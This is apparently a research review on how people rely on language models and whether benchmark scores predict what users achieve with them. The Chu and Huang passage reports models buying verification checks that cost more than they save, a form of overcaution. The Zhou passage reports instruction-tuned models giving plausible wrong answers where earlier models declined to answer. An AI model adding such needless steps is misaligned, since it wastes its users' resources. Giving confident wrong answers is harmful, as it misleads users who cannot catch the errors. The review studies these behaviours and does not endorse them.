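The framework's weak point is its benchmark. Computing it requires the probability that each answer is right given everything the person could see, which is hard to estimate when the questions are long texts because no two are alike. The main calculations treat the recorded outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them. This makes the benchmark very demanding and can exaggerate discrimination loss, although Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, supported the same conclusions. The framework also doesn't show whether a person misjudged the model or their own ability.

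### Joint accuracy, questionnaires and checking

Joint accuracy is the simplest alternative. Unlike the two-stage formulas, it includes the questions on which the person and the model agree. However, it can increase merely because people comply with the model. The translator's result rose from 72 to 76 between models A and B although she had become no better at spotting errors, and it would have risen to 80 if she had accepted every answer from model B. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the accuracy of the final decision. It reports that explanations raised this figure by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but warns against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

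Trust questionnaires have a different weakness because they mostly capture a general readiness to follow advice. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who reported more trust adopted more of both the right and the wrong advice, though both effects were small. Trust ratings in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also had a weak positive correlation (0.26) with how often people used the AI's explanations in their decisions. Those explanations come from the same system as the advice, so using them does not independently check the advice. On the law-school questions, Bo and colleagues even found that people's confidence ratings rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one.

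A third option is to record whether people check the model's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources, since heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look good. For example, a user who never opens a source will look careful if the model answers all her questions correctly during the experiment. Tracking her clicks would reveal this habit before it caused harm.

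Records of which sources a person opens would not show whether her checks work. She can open a source and misread it, or reject a wrong answer from her own knowledge without opening one. Time spent on the advice is no better a measure. In the study by Bo and colleagues, the groups that spent longest on the advice were not the ones that used it most selectively.

### One behaviour, several results

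Raees and Papangelis found no agreed measure in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used the "traditional" view, which compares the person's final answer with the AI's advice and ignores what the person thought at first. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, which classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

The three views can classify the same event differently. Suppose the translator's first answer is wrong, the model gives the same answer, and she keeps it. This is overreliance under the traditional view, is left out under the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and is "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view. If she instead drops a wrong answer for the model's right one, her choice is correct under the first two views and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

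Even measures with the same name can be calculated differently. Raees and Papangelis's formula for overreliance divides wrong switches by all disagreements, which gives 16% for the translator with model A and 8% with model B. Dividing by only the cases where the advice was wrong gives 40% with both models. Eight of the experiments also report a "switch fraction", which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes as how often people adopt the AI's advice when they initially disagree with it. The translator's switch fraction is 64% with model A and 72% with model B. The same behaviour could therefore be reported as overreliance halving, overreliance staying the same, or reliance on the AI increasing.

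Researchers also define "appropriate reliance" differently. Schemmer and colleagues use the term only when a person and a model perform better together than either does alone. By that standard, the translator relies appropriately on model A but not on model B, even though the translator's rates of adopting right and wrong advice are the same for both. In the wider literature, Ibrahim and colleagues found that some researchers report reliance on good and bad advice separately, while others add the two figures or divide one by the other. Still others don't measure reliance and test only whether people do better with the AI than alone.

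When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. If the person then switches to the model's wrong answer, Bo and colleagues count it as overreliance. The formula of Schemmer and colleagues excludes this case because it includes only people whose first answer was right.

For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) defines as

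Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 300 beans, reads the advice "500" and settles on 400, the weight is 0.5. Researchers have to choose a cut-off weight for counting a response as reliance. When Bo and colleagues ran this kind of task with jars of chickpeas and jellybeans, people relied on the advice in 80% of trials if any movement towards it counted, but in only 33% if they had to adopt it almost completely.

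### Why open-ended chat fits badly

The two-stage experiment asks people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which chatbot users often don't do. Committing first may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that people in their study adopted so little of the right advice because they had become attached to their first answers. In their third reanalysis, Guo and colleagues examined an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's followed it at closer to the ideal rate but were no better at choosing when to follow it. A two-stage experiment may therefore underestimate how much people overrely in ordinary use.

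Bo and colleagues say that if a study drops the first stage and shows the advice straight away, paid participants may copy it more than people with a real problem would, because they have little stake in the questions. Their own participants also could not ask follow-up questions and were instructed not to consult other sources, though a careful chatbot user would do both.

Ibrahim and colleagues identify three features of language models that the older measures can't handle. First, a conversation has no single moment of decision. The translator might ask the chatbot whether she may deduct the laptop, mention that she also uses it privately, then ask for a draft letter to the tax office and edit it. By then, the chatbot's suggestions have shaped both what she asks and what she writes. Second, the chatbot's answer can be partly right, so she may keep one paragraph and reject a figure in the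 next. Third, a letter, a career choice or a quarrel with a friend may have no correct answer against which to grade her. Raees and Papangelis likewise found that researchers have designed and tested these measures mostly on tasks with a fixed right answer, and usually study single encounters rather than how reliance develops over time.

For writing and coding, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's draft with the final text, sentence by sentence, to see how much of the model's output she kept. For long conversations, they suggest tracking how her reliance changes from turn to turn. These methods measure how much she relied on the model, but whether that reliance was appropriate also depends on the quality of what she kept.

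One proposal for tasks with no right answer is to judge reliance by outcomes. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired result, which may come days or weeks later. This definition is hard to accept as it stands because it would count an applicant as having overrelied if they followed a chatbot's sound advice on a cover letter and lost the job to a stronger candidate. To show that the advice was at fault, a researcher would need to know how similar applicants fared without it.

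Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers plot how often people rely on an answer against how often such answers are correct. People could converse freely while the researchers still know which statements are false. The results would depend heavily on which errors the researchers plant, because invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than those a model makes itself.

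## Does a higher benchmark score carry over to what people achieve with the model?

A benchmark gives a model the complete question and grades the reply, but a real user may leave out part of the question, misread the reply or overrule it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much difference this makes by putting the same 396 questions to models alone, to people alone, and to people with a model. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects and on which OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported results.

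### The same questions with and without a user

Chang and colleagues preregistered their main study and recruited 650 people in the United States. Everyone first answered three questions alone and then nine more with an unnamed chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller one, chosen at random. People were also randomly assigned to one of two conditions: they either had to commit to an answer before opening the chat ("answer first") or could use it immediately ("direct"). They earned ten cents for each correct answer. They could word their messages however they liked but couldn't copy and paste the question, because people with a real question usually don't have it already written on a screen.

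Chang and colleagues also tested each model alone, 50 times per question, in two formats. In letter-only testing, which some leaderboards use, the model must reply with a single letter. In free-text testing, it can reply in any form, and GPT-4o then extracts its final choice. Scores depended heavily on the format. Llama got 43% of the elementary maths questions right in letter-only testing and 88% in free text, presumably because it could work through the problem before answering. Letter-only scores differed from joint accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores by 10.

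The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures for models alone are from free-text results, and those for people with a chatbot are from the direct group. The first figure under "People alone" is for people assigned to GPT-4o, and the second is for people assigned to Llama.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
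| Elementary maths | 78 / 81 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 41 / 45 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 / 40 | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 / 46 | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 / 79 | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

On average, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. When people worked with the models, the lead shrank to 9 points in the direct group and 5 points in the answer-first group.

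GPT-4o's lead over Llama would have shrunk even if everyone had used the chatbots perfectly. People alone got about 55% of the questions right. Suppose they had kept those correct answers and used the chatbot's answers for the remaining questions, and that the chatbot was equally accurate on both sets. A model with 85% accuracy would have brought them to 93%, and one with 60% accuracy to 82%, which would have cut a 25-point lead to 11 points. Participants actually averaged about 75% with GPT-4o and 67% with Llama. The 8-point lead in the direct group was therefore close to what ideal use would produce, but people with either chatbot scored well below the ideal.

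Chang and colleagues also compared accuracy question by question. The correlation between a model's free-text accuracy and joint accuracy was 0.45 in the direct group and 0.46 in the answer-first group. A limited number of people answered each question, so chance alone would keep the correlation below 1. To estimate this effect, the researchers simulated people who were exactly as likely as the model to get each question right, which gave correlations of 0.88 to 0.94. Model-alone accuracy correlated even more weakly with how much people improved on a question, at 0.26 and 0.27. A prediction that also used people's accuracy without the model did somewhat better, reaching 0.63 for the direct group and 0.55 for the answer-first group.

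### How users lose right answers and rescue wrong ones

Only 34% of the conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user asking nearly the exact question, the chatbot answering it, and the user submitting that answer. The freelance translator might ask, "Can I deduct my laptop?" without mentioning that she also uses it for personal things. A model that would answer the full question correctly could then give her an answer that is wrong for her situation.

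Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 trials alone but that someone using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer in only 36%, and the user submitted a different one. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first message was not a close paraphrase of the question. People often asked something related but left out information that the problem needed. The study's ban on pasting probably made this more common than it would be for someone who could copy from a document.

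People also correctly answered some questions that the models almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these cases (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), the chatbot had given the user the right answer, apparently because the user worded the question differently from the benchmark. In about 10% of these conversations, the chatbot started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later. Other people chose correctly although the chatbot never did, but with four options, some of them must have been guessing.

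People working with GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, the weaker model, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Working with people thus lowered GPT-4o's results and left Llama's about the same, which narrowed the gap between the two models.

Chang and colleagues note that users corrected Llama much more often than GPT-4o. This does not show that people were better at recognising Llama's mistakes, because the study counted corrections as a share of all conversations, and Llama made more mistakes. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because GPT-4o classified the conversations.

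### What the score still predicts

Chang and colleagues conclude that model-alone accuracy "fails to predict" joint accuracy. That is fair for individual questions but too strong for the choice between GPT-4o and Llama. In the direct group, people did better with GPT-4o, which had the higher score, than with Llama in all five subjects, so choosing by score would have been correct. GPT-4o's users improved by about 20 points and Llama's by about 8, though part of that gap arose because GPT-4o's users were slightly weaker on their own.

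The choice of model mattered less than one would expect from the benchmark score. Chang and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably prefer a small model that runs on the user's device if the user's accuracy drops by only a few points.

None of this measures appropriate reliance. In the answer-first group, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. These figures resemble the reliance rates defined earlier, but they include conversations in which the chatbot agreed with the person or gave no answer. A person who changed a right answer to a wrong one may have followed a wrong reply or misunderstood a correct one. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to group the changed answers by what the chatbot said.

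### Programmers, consultants and translators

An earlier experiment with programmers also found that a large difference in benchmark scores can come with a small difference in users' speed. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve coding tasks with one of several models or with none. Among the chat assistants, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short programs, and its users finished tasks about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only about 8% faster, with a margin of error from 11% slower to 25% faster. GPT-4o's users were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's, although they joined the study later and were not randomly assigned. With only 25 to 35 people per condition, the experiment could easily have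 missed moderate differences.

How often programmers accepted a model's suggestions was a poor guide to how much it helped them. They accepted 15% of autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, 9% from CodeLlama-7b and 5% from CodeLlama-34b, though the difference between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. Yet programmers tended to work faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b. Many programmers complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models, a delay that its HumanEval score doesn't reflect. However, its accepted suggestions stayed in the code longer than CodeLlama-7b's.

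In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to none, and experienced professionals graded the work on a scale up to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, grades for work the models produced alone rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, but using a stronger model did not raise their grades.

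Merali concludes that people made the best models' work worse. The averages are consistent with that, but Merali did not measure how much of a model's output people kept. People may never have seen a model's best work if they described the task incompletely, as many participants in *ChatBench* did. The flat trend is also based on only 167 pieces of work. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about a third of a point to a gain of just over a quarter of a point per tenfold increase in computation. Even the top of that range is well below the half-point gain for the models alone.

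The experiment provides only weak evidence that newer models make people faster. Among people who had AI, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 6% reduction in task time, which could easily be due to chance. Merali also reports that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, but that calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so it mixes the benefit of having any model with the benefit of having a newer one.

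An earlier paper with the same main title, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), found that better models improved the finished work of 300 professional translators. Each tenfold increase in computation raised their grades by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale and cut their time by 12%. Model improvements may carry over unusually well in translation, because a translator can give the model the entire source text and knows enough to judge the translation. If she asks about tax instead, she may leave out relevant facts and may not be able to tell whether the answer is right.

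*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one test, for which everyone received the key research paper, people with AI did no better than people without it. Comparing people with and without access shows that models can help, but not whether a higher-scoring model helps more.

### Skill at working with a chatbot

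Two people with the same model can get very different results from it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated each person's ability to answer questions alone and with a chatbot. Their data came from 667 participants in *ChatBench*, so their results are a closer look at the same experiment and not an independent confirmation of it. In their model,

Probability of a right answer alone = logistic(θ − β)

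Probability of a right answer with a chatbot = logistic(κ − β − γ)

Here θ is the person's ability when working alone, κ is her ability with the chatbot, β is the question's difficulty, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when a chatbot is available. The logistic function turns the result into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with a chatbot was 0.34, so the people who did best alone were often not the ones who did best with a chatbot. The correlation was 0.64 in a subgroup who had answered six questions alone instead of three, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.34. People also differed less in ability with a chatbot than without one, with a variance of 0.58 instead of 1.39, which makes the standard deviation about a third smaller.

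People did better with the chatbot if their messages showed more awareness of what information it had and what they needed to tell it, but they did no better when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann call this awareness theory of mind, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others know. Language models rated it from the messages, so a complete, well-worded question might get a high rating and a good answer even if its writer hadn't considered what information the chatbot had.

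Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of error. Their 2025 estimates were 29 and 23 points, so the results depend noticeably on the analysis. They also report that people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and that a model that fails most questions on its own can help people nearly as much as a much stronger one.

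Those two claims depend on how the models were tested. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama alone scored 39%. These figures exactly match the averages over all 396 questions in *ChatBench* when the models could answer only with a letter. When they answered in free text, the averages were 87% and 64%. By that measure, GPT-4o alone scores higher than the people who used it, who averaged about 78%, and Llama gets most questions right. Free text is the fairer comparison because chatbot users don't restrict the model to a single letter.

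Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the chatbot could not solve alone. If the researchers identified those questions from tests in which the chatbot answered with only a letter, it may have been able to solve many of them in an ordinary conversation. They contrast their finding with experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw fixed advice they couldn't reply to. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may help people overcome a model's errors, but the way the researchers tested the chatbots could also explain part of the difference.

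### A proper test across models

Two models aren't enough to establish a correlation between benchmark scores and people's results. If the model with the higher score also gives people better results, the correlation is exactly 1, even if the scores and results are unrelated. With three models, two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must exceed 0.997 with three models, 0.95 with four, 0.63 with ten and 0.44 with twenty. Recruiting more people makes each model's result more precise but doesn't add models. The correlation of 0.45 in *ChatBench* is across questions, not models, so it doesn't establish that models with higher scores give people better results.

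Models also differ in ways other than accuracy, such as how fast they reply, how long their answers are and how often they decline to answer. When a study compares only two models, any of these differences could explain why people did better with one of them. Chang and colleagues originally included a third model, GPT-4o-mini, but dropped it when a pilot with 100 people found no significant difference from GPT-4o. That was sensible for their purposes, but testing whether benchmark scores predict what people achieve also requires pairs of models that show no significant difference.

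A study that could answer the question would include about twenty models or more, some of them equally accurate but different in style. The researchers would then:

1. draw every task from one pool, and test each model alone on those tasks as well as on standard benchmarks;
2. assign each person at random to one unnamed model, in the same interface, and let her word her own questions;
3. record what the model told her and whether it was right, since it may answer her question differently from the benchmark's;
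4. measure separately how often people follow right answers and how often they reject wrong ones;
5. check whether the scores predict both rates, including for models that played no part in working out the relationship.

Merali's experiment with 13 models comes closest to the first two steps, and the conversations in *ChatBench* contain much of what the third step requires. Neither study reports the two rates in the fourth step.

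Measuring how often people reject a model's wrong answers becomes more expensive as models improve, because wrong answers become rarer. Researchers need about 385 wrong answers to estimate the rejection rate to within 5 points. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, that takes 7,700 answers, or 770 people with ten questions each. Studying twenty such models would require more than 15,000 people, and somewhat more because answers from the same person are not independent. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but like planted errors, those might not resemble the ones people meet in everyday use. Testing a model alone is far cheaper, though Kulveit, Leech and colleagues criticise the field for concentrating on what models achieve autonomously in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026).

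### Language models as stand-ins for users

Replacing people with simulated users would remove most of this cost. Chang and colleagues built such a simulator from GPT-4o. It receives a benchmark question and writes the first message a user might send. After each chatbot reply, it either writes another message or chooses a final answer. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159.

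Before fine-tuning, the simulator failed mainly because it did not make the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. The table shows the correlation between each method's results and people's actual accuracy on the test questions.

| Method | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-only score | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Free-text score | 0.49 | 0.61 |
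| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning the simulator raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. But before fine-tuning, simulated users predicted less well than the free-text score, which requires no user. For Llama, the fine-tuned simulator was still only slightly better than that score. The test also used the same two chatbots and the same kinds of question as the training, so it does not show that the simulator would work for models people have not yet tried, which is where researchers would most want to use it.

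*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict which parts of a personalised research report its real reader would dislike. The models did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

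Simulated users may be more useful for training assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people chatted with pairs of assistants side by side and chose between them. They tended to prefer an assistant trained with a fine-tuned user simulator to the original assistant. An assistant trained with another kind of simulator did about as well as the original. The choice of simulator therefore affected which assistant people preferred, but the study didn't measure whether they relied on it appropriately.

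A language model can stand in for people in a study of reliance only if it follows and rejects advice as people do. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) instead tested whether models rely on partners well. They gave seven models 324 scenarios with an imperfect partner, each requiring three successive decisions, such as whether to delegate a task, check the partner's work or take over. The scenarios specified how the partner behaved and the cost of each action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. The share of scenarios in which a model made all three decisions optimally ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

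The other six models often bought checks that cost more than the expected loss they prevented. In one scenario, all six bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip it. Some models also responded to evidence in the right direction but too strongly, choosing costly protection against a partner that had just succeeded.

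A model that makes near-optimal decisions or checks excessively would not simulate a human user realistically. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, most students followed an adviser they had just seen get four questions in a row wrong. A simulated user that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have stopped following the adviser, and a study that used it would have missed the students' overreliance.

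## Can people tell where a higher-scoring model will fail?

The researchers chose the questions in *ChatBench*, but outside an experiment people choose what to use a chatbot for. The translator might use it for her tax questions but not her contracts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) argue that because of this choice, a model with a higher benchmark score can do worse in use than one with a lower score.

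### How a better model can do worse

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions:

Benchmark score = Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question, f is the model and f(x) is its answer. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the share of the benchmark that question x makes up. For ordinary use, Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of use that goes to question x when the model is f:

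Score in use = Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

The benchmark's p(x) is the same for every model, but h(x|f) depends on what the user thinks the model can do. Her belief b(x|f) is the probability she assigns to model f answering question x correctly. For instance, she might use the model only for questions where b(x|f) is above 0.9.

Suppose a user has equal numbers of questions about arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model 1 can do only arithmetic. She notices this and uses it only for arithmetic. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn earlier. She sees it answer the multivariable questions correctly, assumes it can do all mathematics, and uses it for all three subjects.

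| | Arithmetic | Single-variable | Multivariable | Benchmark score | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | right | wrong | wrong | 33% | 100% |
| Model 2 | right | wrong | right | 67% | 67% |

Model 2 can answer every question that Model 1 can, and more, which Vafa and colleagues call dominance. A dominant model scores at least as high on any fixed set of questions, but Model 2 scores lower than Model 1 when people use them.

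They also prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models in which one dominates the other, as long as the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. In the proof, a hypothetical person gives the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The better model then scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. Nobody would choose questions this way, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

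The score in use also doesn't measure how much work a model gets done. With 100 questions of each type, Model 1 gives 100 right answers and leaves 200 questions to the user. Model 2 gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and an unanswered question earns nothing, then Model 1 earns 100 points and Model 2 earns 200 − 100c. Model 1 is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good (c > 1). That is probably not true of ideas for a birthday party, but it may be true of tax returns and drug doses.

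### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people form these beliefs. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw whether it had answered a different question correctly and could revise their estimates. The researchers call the rule linking the observed answer to the revised belief the human generalization function, written b(x|x′, f), where x′ is the question whose answer the participant saw. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, 57 of them from MMLU.

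Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs, since a right answer about a television sitcom, for example, has little bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used it to pick more of those pairs for the survey. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones (46% of the time versus 32%).

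Vafa and colleagues then tested how well eight models matched these expectations. For each pair, they scored the person's estimated belief b against the model's actual result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Match = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The weight α sets how much misplaced confidence in a wrong answer counts. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when she believes the chance of a correct answer is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers divided the average result by the highest possible value, so a perfect match would be 1.

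| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best match of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, where the much smaller Alpaca did best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them for questions the models cannot answer.

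### How strong is the evidence for a reversal?

The gap at the 99% threshold is only 0.013. At that threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the match is roughly one minus people's average belief in wrong answers. This implies that people gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions. If GPT-4 missed 150 of them and beliefs varied by 15 points across questions, chance alone would typically move the GPT-4 average by about a point.

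The result also depends on the measure. On a second measure, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at the 95% threshold and was the worst only at 99%.

GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold is not good evidence that people could predict its errors either. At this threshold, someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right has a match of 0.6 for each right answer and 0.4 for each wrong one. She would score 0.58 with a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.50 with one that is right half the time, although she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones with either model.

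The beliefs in the comparison are estimates. Survey participants judged an unnamed, hypothetical model, and BERT predicted what people would believe about each real one. Those predictions could depend only on the two questions and on whether the model had answered the first correctly. A model that is right more often raises people's expectations more often, including for questions it will get wrong. Some of GPT-4's "false confidence" would therefore appear with any accurate model, even one whose errors were ordinary. Participants also saw only one answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. All eight models are now long out of date.

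A smaller comparison by Vafa and colleagues supports the underlying idea more directly because it used people's actual beliefs. Participants saw how a person or a language model had answered one chemistry or logic question and predicted whether the same person or model would answer another correctly. Their rules for judging people worked less well for models. When they were confident that an answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person.

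### Do people learn with more experience?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to do worse on problems that people find harder. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of 414 school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its results lowered their expectations as problems got harder for people, about half as steeply as other participants did when predicting a person's results.

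In a second experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. If the two kinds were equally common, this would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything if it had a name and other human touches, and 15% did so if it appeared as a "black box". Much like the user in the calculus example, these participants extended their trust from problems where the AI was the better choice to problems where it was not. Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates to make this mistake likely, so the percentages do not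 show how common it is elsewhere.

The same habit can make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that is usually helpful. Some answers addressed a related question, such as where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were less related, though parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Of those who saw the less related answers, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the rest.

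*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they see evidence otherwise. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how far such expectations spread across tasks. They told 240 people that one AI would help with three tasks. The AI was simulated, with its accuracy fixed at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

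Each additional 10 points in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task predicted about 3 additional points in their estimate at the start of the next. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but by about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If the correct revision was from 70% to 60%, they would typically stop at about 65%. The more accurate they believed the AI to be, the more often they let it answer.

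Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict, because a user who knows nothing else about a system can reasonably take its results on one task as weak evidence about another. People also let the AI answer more often on the two tasks where it was more accurate, so they responded to the differences, though slowly. But they had the correct answer after every round, which the translator usually doesn't. These experiments support the part of Vafa and colleagues' argument about how people form beliefs. None of them compares a higher-scoring model with a lower-scoring one, so the evidence for the reversal still comes from the 2024 estimates.

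### Errors on easy questions

If models failed only on questions that look hard, users could avoid errors by relying on them only for questions that look easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this rule would work for 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text, and others were also trained to follow instructions.

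The models did additions, unscrambled anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and transformed information, for example by reordering a schedule. The researchers worded each task in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers, which they classed as correct, incorrect or avoidant. They used a first study with people to rate difficulty from 0 to 100, as the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and a 16-letter anagram scores 97.

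Larger models and those with further training were more accurate. Accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, so human difficulty is a useful rough guide to where a model will fail. But almost no model had a range of easy questions that it reliably answered correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest ones. The exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

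The newer models also declined to answer much less often. Among responses that were not correct, the share that were wrong rather than avoidant rose with model size and again with further training. (This is essentially the ratio that Artificial Analysis now calls the hallucination rate.) GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question, and models did not generally decline more as questions got harder. Part of this change is less worrying than it sounds, because the raw models often "avoided" a question by producing text that was no answer at all. Further training partly replaced this obvious nonsense with plausible mistakes, which are harder for a user to notice.

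In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often judged wrong answers to be correct, typically 10 to 40% of the time according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake was rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. On hard questions, people recognised the difficulty but still approved many wrong answers.

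The newer models were right more often overall, so "less reliable" in the paper's title means that their errors were harder for users to anticipate or catch. The participants were mostly non-experts, which matches the translator's situation. However, the models date from 2020 to 2023, and none used outside tools or reasoned at length before answering. A model that can use a calculator would avoid most of the addition errors. The researchers' university, Universitat Politècnica de València, reports in its news release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that the same problems persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also old by now.

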